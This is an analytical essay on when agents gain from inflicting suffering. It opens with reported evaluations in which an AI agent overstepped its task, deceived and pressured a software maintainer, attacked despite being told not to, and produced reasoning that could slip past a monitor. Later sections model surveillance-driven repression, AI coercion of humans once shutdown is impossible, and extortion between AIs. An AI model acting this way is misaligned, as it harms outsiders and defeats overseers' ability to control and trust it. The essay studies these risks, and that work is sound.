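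AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it usually did in such tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved this way in other runs where it had everything it needed. Models took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic judged the conduct harshly, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) sums it up as severe overreach and dishonesty.

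AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, so the pressure was instrumental. But the agent needed only the maintainer's approval, and it would have gained just as much if he had happily believed the deception as if he had given in to stop the nagging. If the student was upset, that was a by-product, because the agent gained only if other people stopped believing him.

In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) examined why the agent carried on. They went back to the moment before the attack, edited the agent's summary of its own work to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked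 in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The agent often justified its actions by deciding that the maintainer was simulated, and its bad arguments all supported that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Glenn Carle described similar reasoning by his CIA superiors, who took a prisoner's silence as proof that he was hiding something.

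This changes what to expect from speed and commitment. The agent had up to 50 more turns to reconsider, and it persisted. An agent like this might keep up a threat for longer than Baliga and Ely's calculating interrogator would. Any promise it made to stop would also be hard to believe, because what it says about an action poorly predicts whether it will take it. Its access to evidence did not make it good at checking, since it misread the evidence against acting.

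Other models behave similarly, but less often. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight of them in 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer. Two of those six, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they do not suspect it. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret too.

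None of these tests gave a model anything to gain by causing severe pain. The available harms were exposure, delay, a damaged reputation and compromised software. The results show that some current models will deceive and pressure people to reach a goal. They don't measure how often a model would choose suffering as a means, and a model willing to embarrass an executive might still refuse to hurt him.

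### When agents work for other agents

When AISI tested agents to measure what the models could do, it was partly in the position of a leader who sees only the interrogator's report. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. The agents' unsanctioned actions therefore ran from 25 to 28 July, causing a security incident, before general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic.

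A misleading report can also get past a monitor that does read it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A human interrogator who writes that his prisoner "fell" similarly relies on his superiors to accept his account.

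Habits can spread between agents without anyone ordering it. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. AISI reports that later agents found and used them. American soldiers brought a method of torture home from the Philippines in much the same way, but over years rather than the few days at most that the agents took.

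The comparison also fails in other ways. The agents had no salaries to protect and, as far as anyone knows, did not fear punishment, so raising the penalty F in the interrogator's calculation might have no effect. Copies of one model also share their training, so a flaw in the model is present wherever anyone uses it, whereas levels of abuse in a police force depend on the local commander.

The person in charge of an AI agent can put it back in the same situation with slightly different orders and see what it does, which a minister cannot do with an interrogator. Järviniemi's team did almost exactly this with Mythos 5, hundreds of times counting every variation, and could compare its conduct with its answers. Experiments could therefore distinguish policy from drift in AI agents, provided that somebody keeps the records and the agents do not behave differently when they suspect a test.

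### Who could be a victim

Nearly everything so far assumes a human victim. If AI systems can suffer, the number of possible victims could become very large, because anyone with enough computers can copy software.

People who think AI suffering is possible usually argue that a mind depends on how a system is organised and what its parts do, whatever they are made of. On this view, a computer that worked like a brain in the right respects would feel what the brain feels. Their opponents reply that feeling may depend on being a living body that has to keep itself alive, and that a model trained on human writing will talk fluently about pain whether or not it feels any. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, and neither can experiments such as *The Pain Axis*, because the internal pattern strengthened in that study could influence a model's choices without the model feeling pain.

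Ward considers whether an AI could be a person, which would require agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness. The evidence is inconclusive on whether current models have any of these. Even conclusive evidence would not settle whether they can suffer, since a hen can suffer without being able to talk or reflect on its goals.

Whether an agent can gain leverage by threatening a digital mind often depends on what other people believe about that mind. Someone who is convinced it can suffer, and who cares about its suffering, may give in to the threat even if it feels nothing. If nobody believes it can suffer, hurting it brings no leverage, even if its pain is real. Disbelief is also dangerous, because people who are sure a system feels nothing will not spend money to spare it, and any suffering it has would continue as a by-product.

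A captor has less reason to inflict suffering for information when the captive is a digital system than when it is a human. The captor can often search the system's files or examine its workings, which is impossible with a prisoner's memory. Some knowledge may be too hard to extract this way, so the captor might still want the system to disclose it. A model that has learned from human writing might respond to a threat simply because people do. The threat would then work just as well on a system that felt nothing, so the captor would gain nothing by making it suffer.

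## Judging AI deployments

The five questions about when inflicting suffering benefits an agent concern the victim, the motive, the agent's best alternative, the target's belief that compliance will end the suffering, and the agent's losses. The answers suggest whether the incentive to inflict suffering is present, weak, or absent in each of the four uses of AI below. It is present if suffering would plausibly serve the agent better than its best alternative, weak if suffering could help but something else usually works as well, and absent if the agent would lose nothing if the victim felt nothing. All four verdicts are inferences. The first extends findings about existing states, and the last two concern minds that may never exist.

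### A state that watches, detains and interrogates

In the first case the agent is a repressive state and the AI is its tool, so the AI itself need not want anything from the victims. The state uses it to read messages, recognise faces, choose whom to detain and compare prisoners' answers with other records. The victims are people, so they can certainly suffer.

With better information, a state might hurt fewer people, or it might find more people to hurt. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) describes a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones because both hide their views. The dictator therefore pays for welfare and public services for everyone, to keep the moderates from joining the radicals in a protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it is cheaper to lock them up, so Xu predicts that surveillance will lead to more arrests and less welfare.

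China built its Golden Shield surveillance system in stages, so Xu could compare counties that had it with counties that did not. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 of 320 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005. Security spending in those prefectures' counties then rose by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent relative to other counties, depending on how Xu adjusted for earlier differences, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly.

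A later stage put street cameras in 660 pilot counties. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners a year per pilot county, or roughly 60 more a year in total. The average across all counties was 0.13 a year. The effect disappeared in 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

Xu's results are good evidence that surveillance leads to more arrests, but arrests don't measure torture, and the spending figures cover everything from ordinary courts to beatings. Xu also expects surveillance to reduce more violent repression, because police who can stop a protest before it starts have no crowd to attack. The study did not test this.

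In research on Syria, Gohdes (2020, *Repression Technology*) argues that a government that leaves the internet on can use it to find particular opponents, while one that cuts it off loses that information and kills less selectively. In an earlier talk, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted in Syrian provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

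The government also tended to cut the internet when it launched offensives, which could explain some of the difference, since shelling a town kills people indiscriminately whether or not the police can read their messages. But Gohdes adds, in a CPH Tech Policy Brief summarizing her 2023 book, that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime already had people on the ground, as we would expect if the internet mattered because it provided intelligence. A larger share of killings being targeted also does not mean that fewer people were killed.

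Surveillance can also create a new reason to interrogate people. The Syrian government detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords, according to the same brief. A password may exist only in its owner's memory, and the police can test it in seconds. Better technology can remove this reason. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that Egypt's government put software on dissidents' phones that let it read their files and emails without asking them for anything, then used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

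Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression replaces violence or accompanies it. They compared yearly changes in digital repression in dictatorships between 2001 and 2017 with changes in an index of torture and political killings. Violence increased as digital repression rose, even when they left out civil wars and years in which a regime collapsed. If governments had been replacing violence with digital repression, violence should have fallen.

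However, only one of the six items in their measure of digital repression is about monitoring people. The others cover censorship, filtering, shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives to social media. Shutdowns may account for much of the result, since governments often use them alongside mass violence. In November 2019, for example, Iran cut off the internet while its security forces attacked protesters, which helped to hide the violence. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of shutdowns in India fits the targeting of political opponents, although governments usually justify shutdowns as impartial responses to threats. So Frantz and colleagues show that digital repression as a whole accompanies violence, but not that surveillance does so by itself.

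Surveillance may also keep people quiet without any violence. According to a summary of a later talk by Xu in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), an experiment found that both types of surveillance it compared deterred people from taking part in politics. A national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion supported the finding. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people who know the state is watching begin to regulate themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider how risky disobedience is. If Chen and Zhan are right, a state that relies on cameras alone may eventually want to remind people that those caught on camera are punished.

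The comparison formula shows how surveillance can reduce one motive for inflicting suffering and strengthen another. Suppose a state faces a strike and wants to learn the organisers' names and keep the streets quiet, and that each goal is worth 100 to it (all numbers are illustrative).

| Aim | Surveillance | Best alternative to torture | p_s | c_s | p_a | c_a | Torture yields | Alternative yields |
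|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Poor | Informers | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Names | Good | Searching records | 0.5 | 20 | 0.7 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Quiet | Poor | Welfare for everyone | 0.5 | 40 | 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Quiet | Good | Welfare for everyone | 0.6 | 20 | 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Quiet | Good | Stopping the organisers | 0.6 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 40 | 48 |

Good surveillance makes torturing people for names more effective, because the police can check the names they get. But it improves their ability to find names without torture far more, so they no longer have a reason to torture for information.

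The deterrence motive moves in the opposite direction. With poor surveillance, the police have to hurt many people to frighten the few who matter, and the bystanders' families turn against the state. With good surveillance they can choose the organisers, so c_s falls from 40 to 20 and torture overtakes welfare. Selective punishment also makes obedience look safer, because workers can see that the police left the obedient alone. (This advantage is smaller if the software often identifies the wrong people.)

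In the last row, a state that uses surveillance to find the organisers can also cancel their train tickets or lock them up, which works whether or not they suffer. Torture is then the better choice for the state only if the fear it spreads raises the chance of quiet by more than 8 percentage points. It might do so if the state expects new organisers to replace the current ones, because locking up the current ones would not deter their replacements.

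The incentive to inflict suffering is therefore present, mainly for deterrence, while the information motive is weak wherever records contain the answer. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate because there is direct evidence that surveillance leads to arrests and that digital repression accompanies violence, but hardly any that separates torture from imprisonment. A study that measured torture as surveillance was introduced could change the conclusion if it found that torture fell while protest stayed low. Both democracies and dictatorships are still expanding these systems, according to Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*.

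### An office agent and the person in its way

Suppose a company's AI agent has to send a payment by Friday and an accountant refuses to approve it. She can suffer, and pressure might change her mind. But the agent only needs her to cooperate, not to suffer. The same was true of the executive in the blackmail experiments.

Nagging depends more on how it feels to the recipient. If the accountant found the thirtieth message as pleasant as the first, she would have less reason to give in. The agent therefore has some reason to irritate her, but nothing about the payment gives it a reason to cause her severe pain.

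The agent also has many alternatives, such as explaining why the payment is urgent, asking her manager, or reporting that it could not finish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval is worth 10. Asking the manager succeeds 50 per cent of the time and involves a loss of 1, so its expected value is 4. Pressuring her succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but the company may notice and withdraw the agent, which is an expected loss of 4, so the expected value is 3. If nobody reads the agent's messages and that loss falls to 1, pressuring her has an expected value of 6 and becomes the better choice.

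Poor oversight can therefore make pressure worthwhile for an agent in an ordinary office. Even then, most of the pressure it can apply consists of losses, delays and lies, which cause distress only as a by-product. The agent also cannot easily make a credible promise to stop, because it will have more payments to make next month. An accountant who gives in once may expect the same treatment again.

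An agent doing office tasks has no instrumental incentive to cause severe suffering and only a weak one to cause milder distress. The conclusion about severe suffering deserves fairly high confidence because it follows from what the tasks require and does not depend on the model being kind. An agent that overestimates how well pressure works could still choose to use it.

The verdict would change if the agent controlled something a person needs. An agent that decides who gets sick pay could get an employee to withdraw a complaint by making her life miserable. Being able to appeal to a human would give her a way out and make it more likely that someone would stop the agent.

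### Simulated people

An AI might learn about people by simulating them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the danger that such simulations could suffer, which he called mind crime. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) summarises his argument and adds to it.

In this argument, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, creates simulated people to understand human psychology or predict how a society will react to something. It puts them in various situations and deletes them afterwards. If the simulations are detailed enough to be conscious, a simulated person in a frightening situation is really afraid. A computer could run a great many of these simulations, and Bostrom thinks that simulated minds might one day outnumber all others.

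Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, for example to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. Such a simulation could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout evolutionary history. They suggest an AI might do this because it cares only about humans or sufficiently similar minds, or because it does not care about suffering at all.

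Whether a simulated mind would have experiences is controversial. The incentive also depends on whether useful predictions require simulations so detailed that they might be conscious, and often such predictions do not. An insurer can predict how many people will claim after a flood without modelling anyone's grief, and a language model can predict what a frightened person might write, whether or not the model feels anything.

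Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct prediction is worth 100 to the AI. A detailed simulation is right 95 per cent of the time and uses computing power worth 30, while a rough model is right 90 per cent of the time and uses computing power worth 5. The detailed simulation has a net value of 65 and the rough model 85. If a correct prediction is worth 1,000, the net values are 920 and 895, so the detailed simulation is better. Unlike in the garrison example, higher stakes change the choice here because extra detail improves the chance of success. The danger is therefore greatest for an AI with very high stakes and a lot of cheap computing power.

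An AI can have a reason to run a detailed simulation without having a reason to want suffering in it. If it is studying how a city would respond to a famine, it needs simulated citizens who queue, steal and flee as real ones would. Their suffering is a by-product if the AI could get the same behaviour from citizens who felt nothing. If nobody can separate the behaviour from the feeling, it is unclear whether the AI has a use for the suffering, as with hunger in a siege. The AI clearly has a use for it only when studying suffering itself, for instance to find out whether a treatment relieves it.

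Sotala and Gloor discuss West's optimistic argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became more efficient than factory farming, for example, the farms could disappear without anyone becoming kinder. Similarly, an AI that did not care about simulated minds would still spare them if a rough model needed less computation and was nearly as accurate.

West acknowledges that a desire for efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters. A player who kills thousands of opponents wants them to fight and fall convincingly but, unless the player is a sadist, does not care whether they feel it. A developer or AI that is also indifferent will not spend resources on removing their ability to feel.

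For most purposes, then, the incentive to cause suffering in simulations is weak, and the larger danger is suffering as a by-product. Confidence in this conclusion is low because nobody knows what makes a simulation conscious or how much detail the best predictions need. The conclusion would change if researchers found that no system can accurately predict people in distress without suffering itself. Accurate predictions would then require simulated people who can suffer, and their suffering would be part of the method.

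### Digital workers and pain

A capable AI might delegate work to many smaller programs or robots. Sotala and Gloor call the ones that can suffer "suffering subroutines", a term from the writer Brian Tomasik. They argue by analogy with animals, which pull away from a fire because it hurts and avoid it afterwards. Evolution has produced something like pain in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to produce this behaviour. An AI might therefore build its workers to feel pain if that was the most efficient way to make them obedient and careful.

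Humans evolved to feel empathy, which gives us some protection against treating one another like this. Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI that ruled alone and didn't need anyone's cooperation might have no reason to develop empathy.

They also suggest that such workers might have negative feelings without the positive ones. The psychologist Fredrickson hypothesized that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away in fear, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities such as play, through which people gain skills, friends and other resources. A manager that supplies everything its workers need and wants to stay in control may have little use for workers who build their own resources, so it could create workers that feel fear but hardly any joy.

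Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers, might do more work than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on what is profitable also happening to be good for the workers.

These arguments show how an agent could have an incentive to inflict pain, but not that pain would be the best tool. Evolution acted on animals that could not read instructions, and it could only modify what already existed. An AI manager can tell an AI worker what to do, rewrite it, or replace it with a copy of a better one. Unlike a minister supervising an interrogator, it may also be able to inspect everything the worker did.

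Steering an AI worker does not obviously require negative feelings. Suppose a program scores three possible actions −10, −2 and 3, and picks the highest. If its designer adds 100 to each score, they become 90, 98 and 103, and the program makes the same choice. The shift can change behaviour in some tasks. For example, a program that decides how long to keep working may work longer if each further step now earns points, and the designer would have to correct for that. Nobody knows whether a negative score ever feels like anything, but differences between scores can guide a program even if none of them is below zero.

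Sotala and Gloor describe the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move from good states towards better ones and never need to suffer. A worker with such a mind would leave a fire because everywhere else felt better. Nobody knows whether a mind like this could be built, or whether it would react to danger as quickly as one that feels pain.

If a painless design works equally well, the manager would lose nothing by using it, but it may not look for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing the design uses up 1,000,000 units of output, and that each painless worker then produces one unit more than a worker that feels pain. A manager indifferent to suffering gains from the change only if it needs more than a million workers. If the two designs produce the same amount, it never gains, and if painless workers produce slightly less,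 a larger workforce gives it more reason to use workers that feel pain. Large numbers of workers therefore favour whichever design is slightly more productive.

Even an AI that disliked suffering might not wait for the better design. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that wants to maximize happiness minus suffering and takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A day's delay would then lose more than 8 × 10^18. If such an AI already had robots that could do the job but could also suffer, it might send them at once.

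In that case the suffering would be a by-product, since the AI manager would use painless robots instead if it had them. The suffering would be a means if the manager used the pain itself to make its workers obey. For that to work, the workers would also have to connect the pain with disobedience, because they would learn nothing from pain that came whatever they did.

A manager has a weak incentive to inflict suffering on workers it designs from scratch. It may have an incentive to do so with emulations of human brains, because pain already affects how a human brain behaves, and redesigning one to work without it could be very difficult. Confidence is low in both cases. The most useful evidence would come from comparing two otherwise identical kinds of worker, one with something like pain and one without, to see which learned faster and made fewer serious mistakes. But researchers would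 first have to know which of them could suffer, and the experiment itself might cause suffering.

How common such suffering would be also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. Sotala and Gloor argue that if very simple programs can suffer, a careless AI is more likely to create large numbers of them unintentionally. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests that suffering requires a particular way of representing oneself. If so, it may be rarer, and a manager that wanted to use suffering would have to build in that self-representation deliberately.

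## Judging conflicts that involve AI

Even bitter enemies usually have a reason to settle. Suppose two sides want the same resources, worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 40. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses this bargaining model, developed by the political scientist James Fearon, to study conflict between people and AI systems.

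Two sides in a conflict do not necessarily have a use for suffering, since brute force works without it. Suffering becomes useful when one side wants the other to hand something over, reveal something or stay passive. The five questions about when suffering is useful can therefore have different answers for different conflicts. The verdicts below, like those on AI deployments, are all inferences.

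### Why rational agents fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. (An AGI is an AI with broadly human abilities.) They trace conflict to private information, an inability to commit, miscoordination and preferences for conflict.

Private information can leave two sides with incompatible expectations. If war would destroy a fifth of resources worth 100, and each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 56 from fighting, and no division of the 100 gives both that much. The same problem arises whenever the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent. The sides could compare their evidence, but each can gain by exaggerating its strength, and an honest account might show the enemy where to attack.

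A commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides agree about each side's odds of winning. A side that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's agreement, but it will gain by breaking it later, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing weapons that would have changed the balance of power.

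Two sides can miscoordinate because many different settlements are better than war, and each side may hold out for the one it likes best, expecting the other to back down. Finally, a spiteful agent may prefer a fight to any settlement the other side would accept, so it doesn't see the conflict as a loss.

Fearon also suggested that sides might fight over something they cannot divide. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a solution from another political scientist, Robert Powell. If both countries trust a war simulator, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in a real war, without the fighting. This solution depends on the loser's commitment to hand over the territory.

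Greater capability could help most with problems of private information and commitment. Di Giovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that computer agents might avoid some conflicts by becoming more transparent to one another. For example, an AI could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect, although the rival would need to know that the copy was genuine. Clifton and colleagues expect that early competition could make such methods risky to adopt, and that some commitments may be too hard to verify.

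Disclosure and commitment don't determine which of several good settlements agents choose, and they don't change what the agents want. Very capable AIs could therefore still fight because they fail to coordinate or because they prefer conflict.

### A government fighting an insurgency

Insurgents often hide among villagers who feed them and warn them about patrols. A government that wants to stop this has two motives for hurting villagers: to get information from them and to deter them from helping. It may use AI to analyse phone records and aerial photographs, and to decide whom to suspect.

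The government has less control here than a state that watches and arrests people in its own cities. Goldstein cites research showing that states with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war. Such states probably also keep poor records, which would leave AI less to search, so a villager's memory may be the best source on where the rebels sleep. Police may also be unable to enter the village to arrest anyone.

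Mistakes by the software also affect the deterrence motive. Suppose 100 of a district's 10,000 adults help the rebels, and the software flags 90 per cent of these helpers but also 5 per cent of everyone else. It then flags 90 helpers and 495 other people. If the government punishes everyone flagged, about 85 per cent of its victims would be innocent.

Each villager is still much safer staying out of the war, with a 5 per cent chance of punishment instead of 90 per cent, so the threat may keep many villagers passive. But some relatives and friends of the 495 innocent victims may join the rebels in anger. Reducing the software's false alarm rate to 1 per cent would cut the number of innocent victims to 99 and probably reduce the backlash.

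If the rebels kill informers, obeying the government does not make a villager safe, so protecting villagers might win more cooperation than threatening them again. The government can also pay for information or offer rebels an amnesty. Fear has often failed to deter committed fighters. In Guatemala, for example, killings by insurgents showed no clear change after torture.

The government has an incentive to inflict suffering when it wants to frighten undecided civilians or needs information that only they have. The incentive is weak against committed fighters, because capturing them works whether or not they are afraid. Confidence in these judgments is fairly low because the evidence comes from wars without modern AI and mostly measures attacks, which do not show whether villagers stopped helping the rebels. If a study found that protection and payment reduced this help as much as fear did,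 the incentive to make civilians suffer would also be rated weak.

### An AI that people resist

Goldstein argues that if people try to stop a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with theirs, the conflict could easily become a war. The first reason is private information. Nobody has fought a war against an AI, and nobody can tell from its score on a multiple-choice test how likely it is to win. Some leaders may assume that AIs can never be more than docile servants and put humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent. Since war would destroy a fifth of the resources, as before, no settlement is then possible if the AI thinks its own chance is above 25 per cent.

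It is hard for an AI to commit to a bargain when it may become much stronger, perhaps suddenly. People cannot rely on a bargain that the AI will soon be able to break, so they may attack early, and the AI may strike first because it expects this. A compromise over an off switch is hard to reach for a similar reason, since accepting the switch weakens the AI and refusing it leaves the AI free to grow stronger.

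Goldstein's third concern is that people and AIs may be unable to agree on limits to a war. He describes a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side observes limits, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limits are therefore worth observing only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can expect restraint from each other partly because both have cities and civilians to protect. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

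This asymmetry could make people easier to coerce than the AI, because they would have no AI civilians to threaten in return and the AI itself might be unable to suffer. But Goldstein's explanation of why war might start and spread doesn't show why anyone would want suffering. An early attack to destroy an enemy's weapons or computers would work just as well if nobody suffered.

The AI has a clearer use for fear if it needs people's work. Suppose it relies on human engineers to run its power stations, and that their cooperation is worth 100 to it. (The figures are invented.)

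| Situation | Chance that threats work | Loss from threatening | Threats yield | Chance that payment works | Loss from paying | Payment yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can still shut the AI down | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 60 |
| People can no longer strike back effectively | 0.8 | 5 | 75 | 0.8 | 20 | 60 |
| Robots run the power stations | – | 5 | −5 | – | 20 | −20 |

In these examples, the AI only wants electricity and doesn't hate anyone. While people can shut it down, it does better by paying them than by threatening them. Once they can't, threats become more attractive. When robots take over the engineers' work, the AI gains nothing from the engineers' obedience, so it has no reason to threaten or pay them.

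An AI that depends on people can therefore have an incentive to coerce them even if it isn't hostile to them. Its dependence also gives people something to bargain with, and Goldstein argues that trade would make peace more valuable to both sides. The incentive to coerce also depends on the kind of work. Stalin's repression seems to have made Red Army soldiers more obedient but less willing to show initiative, so an AI that needed its engineers to solve unfamiliar problems might prefer to pay them rather than coerce them.

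An AI with its own robots might also depend on people in a weaker sense, because it needs them not to sabotage its equipment. It could prevent sabotage by frightening them, but it could also disarm them, lock them out or kill them. The last three methods don't require people to suffer, though they might still suffer terribly as a by-product.

If the AI became so powerful that people could neither help nor hinder it, it would have nothing to gain from their fear. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills and thinks that models of strategic conflict no longer apply when the difference in power is so great.

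An AI has an incentive to inflict suffering when it still needs people's work but their retaliation is no longer a threat. The incentive is weak while people can shut the AI down, and absent once the AI needs them neither to help nor to stay out of its way. Confidence in this pattern is moderate, but nobody knows how long the dangerous period would last. It might not occur at all if robots could replace human workers before people lost the ability to shut the AI down.

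### Threats against an agent that cares about others

An agent that cannot suffer may still care about those who can, so others may be able to coerce it by threatening them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

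The same could happen between two powerful AI systems, with people, animals or digital minds in place of the farm animals. The victims have nothing the threatener wants and can't end the threat. Their suffering matters to the threatener only because the other AI would give something up to prevent it. If both AIs knew that the victims felt nothing, the threat wouldn't work.

Forethought gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to create, agents could destroy most of the future's value by using even a small share of their resources to carry out threats. Agents with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought says it has not investigated threats in depth.

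The argument shows that caring about others can make an agent vulnerable, but a threatener still has to think the other agent is likely enough to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. By the threat calculation used for deterrence, her threat is worth making only if the chance that he pays is more than one in three. The calculation is the same if she threatens to hurt animals instead and Bob would pay up to $10,000 to protect them.

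If Bob pays once, others may threaten him too. After ten payments, he would have lost as much as if he had refused the first demand. So he has a reason to refuse from the start, and Alice has no reason to threaten someone she knows will refuse. The United States has a similar public policy on ransom demands from terrorists.

This objection is not decisive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious winner. Alice might see that Bob will refuse and leave him alone, but it is just as plausible that Bob would see that Alice is committed to carrying out her threat and give in. Refusing may also be especially hard for a caring agent, because the animals would bear the consequences of its policy.

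Alice's threat has the usual credibility problem, because hurting the animals after Bob has refused would cost her $500 and get her nothing from him. Bob also has to believe that paying will end the matter, which is difficult because he would still have $9,000 and Alice would know that he pays when threatened.

Even a believable threat may be worse for Alice than the alternatives. In the same source, Bob can destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to do so when she carries out her threat, her loss after a refusal rises from $500 to $2,500. Threatening him may also end a profitable trading relationship, worth an illustrative $300 in the table.

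| Situation | Chance of payment needed to break even | Alice's average gain if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation and no trade to lose | 33% | $400 |
| Loss of trade | 53% | $100 |
| Retaliation | 71% | −$400 |
| Retaliation and loss of trade | 80% | −$700 |

Bob's retaliation targets Alice's own money. A caring AI could not protect the animals by threatening to hurt other animals, since that would bother the AI but not Alice. Others who care about the same victims might help the AI punish Alice, which would make the threat even less attractive.

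Two AIs can often get more of what they want through trade than through conflict. For example, one might prefer resources in our solar system while the other is happy with distant galaxies. Forethought expects that superintelligent AIs will be able to make contracts that neither side can break. It also warns that trade may achieve little if both agents always want more resources and have incompatible uses for them. Such agents would have less to lose by making threats.

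An AI could also use force instead of threats. A much stronger AI could take what it wanted, while a much weaker one would have to fear retaliation. Threats are therefore most likely to appeal to AIs of similar strength, or to a strong AI that would destroy the resources by fighting over them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of prosecution is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare among people. Two independent AIs might not be subject to any court, and Forethought doubts that every group would necessarily accept a legal system that prevented threats.

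The incentive is weak overall, because a threatener has to overcome all of these obstacles at once and could often trade instead. A threatener would have the incentive against an agent that was known to give in, could not retaliate and had little to trade. Confidence in this judgment is low, since the theory does not establish which side would prevail and nobody has observed two AIs of this kind. The judgment could change if experiments showed that caring AIs usually gave in even when they could retaliate. Even a weak incentive could matter a great deal if there were billions of possible victims.

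### When the other side has refused

The worst suffering would come from threats that fail, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, though it may still frighten people. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes how two capable AIs might reach this point. Each locks a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before it can check what the other has done. By the time they find out, the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can back down.

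The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to withdraw any demands that turn out to be incompatible. But each might worry that the other would exploit its flexibility by demanding more. Clifton compares such commitment races to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can gain by throwing out the steering wheel first. Transparency may help, because a driver who sees that the other has no steering wheel can swerve. But it may also make matters worse, because throwing out the wheel is useful only if the other driver can see it.

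Suppose one AI has threatened to hurt people, another AI has refused its demand, and the first can still choose not to carry out the threat. Clifton notes that causing the harm would directly leave the threatener worse off and might provoke retaliation.

As in the deterrence calculation, an AI that cares only about results would inflict the suffering it threatened only to make onlookers believe its later threats. An AI that has defeated all its rivals has nobody left to influence in this way.

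Better ways of inspecting AIs could remove this motive. If others could read an AI's code and see what it would do, they would not need to judge it by what it had done to earlier victims. But inspection would not help the AI's victims if it had irrevocably committed to a threat, because it would carry out the threat even if nobody could gain from it any longer.

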